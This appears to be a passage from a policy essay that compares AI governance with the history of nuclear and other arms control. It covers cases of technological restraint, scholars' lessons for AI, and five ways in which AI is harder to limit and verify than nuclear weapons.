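The opposite bias makes cases of restraint easy to overlook. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments gave up radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but he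 says many need much more analysis.

The motives are hard to establish. Some projects looked too expensive or unworkable, others ended because of infighting or political instability, and in a few cases officials seem to have worried about the risks. If the list is roughly right, restraint is more common than people think, but expert groups may be responsible for only a small part of it.

Participants also supply much of the evidence that these groups had influence. Shanahan vouched for the private talks on nuclear weapons, and Schelling for the seminar's effect on Kennedy's officials. Even the claim that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium, which Vermeer repeats, comes from a 2008 article by Berg. Participants know things that no outsider does, but few of them could know what would have happened without them.

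It is hard to tell how much the experts affected the outcome. *The emergence of cooperation* traces the ABM Treaty to their ideas. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* argues that private talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators keen on extensive limits. But it doubts that the treaty depended on the talks, because the bargaining might have led to a similar result without them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, and finds similar warnings in several. One of these, a detailed study of the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the war, could conclude only that he had limited or ambiguous success.

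Nobody can observe what would have happened without an expert group, so the best substitute is to compare policy before and after the group's work, over a short interval in which little else changed. Two examples are American policy on atomic energy before and after the consultants' report, and the footnote on mirror organisms in the American policy of 2026. Such comparisons can show that a group changed a text, but not that the text made anybody safer.

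### What scholars have concluded about AI

Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). States can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms into institutions, organised communities of experts can catalyse arms control, and many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from the complexity of a system in ordinary use. He therefore considered promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate, which is a serious criticism of statements like the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. His claim about experts fits the evidence if "catalyse" is taken literally, to mean that experts can speed up arms control that could happen without them but cannot bring it about where it is otherwise impossible.

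Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say that AI is too different. She finds that writers use it in three ways, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike:

- They borrow concepts. One model combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a race for patents, and shows how spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.
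- They look for warnings. Many writers discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of them stress how badly the original would fit.
- They use old proposals to make radical new ones respectable. If governments could seriously discuss international ownership of uranium in 1946, somebody can propose the same for computing power.

This is convincing for warnings, since a difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be the reason a policy would fail. It is less convincing for concepts, which can carry hidden assumptions, as "mutual assured AI malfunction" does. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

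Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model for governing AI depends on its risks and the resources it requires. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If it poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

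A frontier model can fit two of these descriptions, since it is extremely expensive to train and cheap to copy. Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as having no dual use, because he treats biological weapons separately. That is a large omission, as the Soviet programme shows. His advice on timing has held up better. He expected a moratorium on AI research to fail without agreement about the risks, and noted that many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored their own request for a pause.

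CNAS looks for precedents in attempts to limit the industrial weapons of about 1900. A ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry, but states did sometimes ban particular products of industry. Simple, complete bans worked best. Rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets and not others collapsed in wartime. Detailed rules for new weapons also became outdated. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas but not canisters, and Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War.

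The think tank recommends unofficial talks that include engineers, and a great deal of patience. The leading military powers discussed arms control in seventeen years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results. The think tank also finds that limits tend to build on earlier limits, as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions probably built on the 1997 ban on landmines. AI has few earlier limits to build on, and some of the nuclear ones are lapsing. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

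### Five ways in which AI is different

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bomb, so an expert group has to reach chief executives as well as presidents. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were, and that large sums of money may compromise some of them. These commercial ties make agreement within a group harder to trust. Private development also removes the bottleneck that NIH had.

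Copying software costs almost nothing. Unlike stolen plutonium, stolen model weights also remain with their owner, and the thief can make more copies. This weakens control of a bottleneck more than it weakens other ways of limiting a technology. The American government failed to stop the spread of free encryption software, and would have similar trouble with a model that anyone can download.

Chips are the obvious alternative target for limits on AI, because few companies can make the best ones. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. CNAS warns that such controls push the excluded country to build its own chip industry. Chip controls also do nothing about a model that somebody has already released.

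Outsiders can see very little of what an AI system can do, which makes verification harder. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No measurement of an AI system would convince all experts in the same way. Even after a successful inspection, a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

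CNAS suggests limiting things that other countries can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only those that choose their own targets. A more hopeful work that Hatz reviewed argues that states could verify an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear treaties, provided they concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Leaders are also more uncertain when they cannot see what other countries are doing. This makes them more willing to listen to experts, but the experts may be unable to settle the question, as happened with the seismologists in 1959.

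Developers give up more by holding back a technology when it is commercially valuable. This difference is probably the biggest obstacle to limiting AI, because having little to give up is the condition that comes closest to being necessary. Maas's *Paths Untaken* lists features that made it easier for a country or company to give up a technology on its own: a long development time, an uncertain payoff, no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. A mirror bacterium fits most of this list. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model as they go, and *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) adds that AI matters increasingly to economic competitiveness and military power. Sales do give outsiders some leverage, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules.

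AI also changes faster than experts and diplomats usually work. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty took two and a half years, and the arguments behind it had taken most of a decade to reach Moscow. Anthropic's figures on automated research changed greatly in five months of 2026. This speed weakens counterpart groups because they need years to build trust, and it weakens verification because a threshold can go out of date during negotiations. It may also bring more triggering events.

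Hatz notes that the most relevant historical analogy may now change faster than scholars can study it. This speed also makes it harder to write a good rule. Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted to stop because the method would look much the same a year later. An equally precise limit on AI may soon fail to cover the dangerous systems, just as the ban on gas shells did not cover gas released from canisters.
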